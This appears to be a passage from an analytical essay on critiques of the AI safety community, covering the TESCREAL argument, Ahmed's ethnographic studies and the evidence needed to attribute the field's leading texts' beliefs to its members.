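Gleiberman calls the double message deliberate but has "no doubt" that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good. People can be sincere about a goal while being evasive about what it is. Showing that the founders set out to deceive would require evidence such as their private correspondence from 2011 and 2012.

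### The TESCREAL argument

Gleiberman traces effective altruism's core agenda to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping ideologies:

- **Transhumanism**
- **Extropianism**, an early and strongly libertarian form of transhumanism
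- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that superintelligent machines are coming and that people should help bring about a good version of them
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space
- **Rationalism**, the movement around LessWrong
- **Effective altruism**
- **Longtermism**

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that the values behind them go back to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres conclude that attitudes such as racism and ableism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", where they lead to systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They say that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.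 They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

Critics have objected most to the bundling. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist think tank, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Brennan, in the EA-linked magazine Asterisk, objected that it treats quite different movements as a single bloc. All three writers are close to these ideologies, but their objection has some merit. Yudkowsky belongs in the bundle on almost any reading, yet he wants a worldwide ban on the technology that these ideologies supposedly drive people to build.

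According to *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Gebru answers that people who call for a halt still add to the hype, because they tell everyone how powerful the systems are. She may well be right about the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings, but he could be helping AI companies sell their products and still believe everything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

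An idea's origins also don't establish why people hold it now. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, its claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI. Globaia adds that not everyone linked to those ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. An engineer who has never heard of cosmism could be building what cosmists want without being a cosmist.

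The claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread is about people, so tracing where ideas came from can't establish it. Researchers could test it by giving the same questionnaire on racism and disability to staff at AGI companies and to similar engineers elsewhere. If the answers were about the same, the AGI staff's prejudices would be a problem they share with the rest of the industry rather than one peculiar to these ideologies.

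Fieldwork can also help show what members believe. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has been documenting AI researchers from the inside, met one who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did. Qureshi quotes Sun as saying that she didn't think this was a majority or even a common belief in the AI labs, but thought it made progress on policy and safety harder. A critic who assumed that most lab staff share this researcher's view would be wrong, but the view could still matter.

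*Whose Safety?* also uses Gebru and Torres's work on the movement to build AGI to describe a different group, the AI safety movement. The two movements overlap at companies such as Anthropic, but someone who campaigns for a ban on AGI belongs only to the safety movement.

### What Ahmed and colleagues asked

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and her colleagues, is closer to a study of the community itself. It examines how members develop and maintain the community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. Such a study can show how an idea gets from a book to a job advert, but not how many of the applicants believe it.

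*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls its study an ethnography, reports close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of "epistemic monoculture". These are good reasons to suspect that people think alike, but they aren't proof, because people also need shared jargon to disagree. Two researchers arguing about instrumental convergence will sound very much alike to an outsider.

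Ahmed said on Overthink that her team started the research in 2022. To find out who does AI safety work, they began with the FTX Future Fund, which effective altruists ran. That would over-represent people whom effective altruists chose to fund, much as Gleiberman's selection over-represents leaders. Ahmed also described a "canon" that newcomers read, made up of *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books.

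She is one of the main scholars whom critics cite on the community's shared values, yet she regards members' beliefs as an open question. She said most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, but not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, and later arrivals had other motives. Some people wore effective altruism merchandise while saying that they just liked the community. She recommended Gleiberman's work, but wondered whether people who join know about the public and core versions of effective altruism, and how far they believe in the causes.

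Later papers often lack this caution. *Whose Safety?* describes the community in Ahmed's study as researchers "bound by shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk". If that commitment defines membership, members share it by definition, so this is not an empirical finding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against defining the field by catastrophic risk. A broader definition would presumably change the community's average view of Bostrom even if no one changed their mind.

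The field has also changed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically homogeneous, but reports that the field has since expanded to include technical governance and system safety. A description that fitted the recipients of Future Fund grants in 2022 may not fit people working in these newer areas.

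### Influence without acceptance

A text can shape a whole institution even if few people there agree with it. Suppose a donor is persuaded by *Superintelligence* and pays for 100 research jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist. Of the people hired, 30 accept the book's argument, 45 like the technical problems and 25 mostly worry about criminals misusing AI. A text could also persuade many people without influencing the institution, for example if a thousand dentists accepted everything in the book but stayed in dentistry.

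Influence matters more for some purposes. A government that wants to know what this institution will fund next year should study the donor, and Gleiberman's methods suit this well. If the donor loses interest, the work may stop no matter how many of the staff still believe in it. But a journalist who writes that all 100 researchers fear a superintelligent takeover is wrong about 70 of them.

Several kinds of evidence would count against attributing a text's beliefs to members, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

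Leading texts are clearly a poor guide to members' beliefs when members know the argument and reject its premises. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, based on a standard list of questions. Many held traditional views, such as that misaligned takeover is the main threat, but the interviewer found more opposition to those views than expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might infer. The sample is too small to show how common the opposition is, but it shows that opposition exists even among experts, the readers one would expect to follow the texts most closely.

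Members who joined for other reasons are weaker evidence against attributing the leading texts' beliefs to members. Someone may take a safety job for the salary and find the arguments convincing a year later, just as Mindermann, one of the effective altruists Gleiberman quotes, came for global poverty and left caring about existential risk. Such people count against the attribution only if they say they still don't accept the arguments.

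The fact that some members have never read the texts is even weaker evidence against attributing the texts' arguments to them. People pick up ideas from colleagues, courses and podcasts, and some respondents to Field's survey agreed with something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. If a member who hasn't read the texts rejects an argument in them, that counts against the attribution, just as it would if she had read them. If she accepts it, the critic is right about her beliefs, though perhaps wrong about where she got them.
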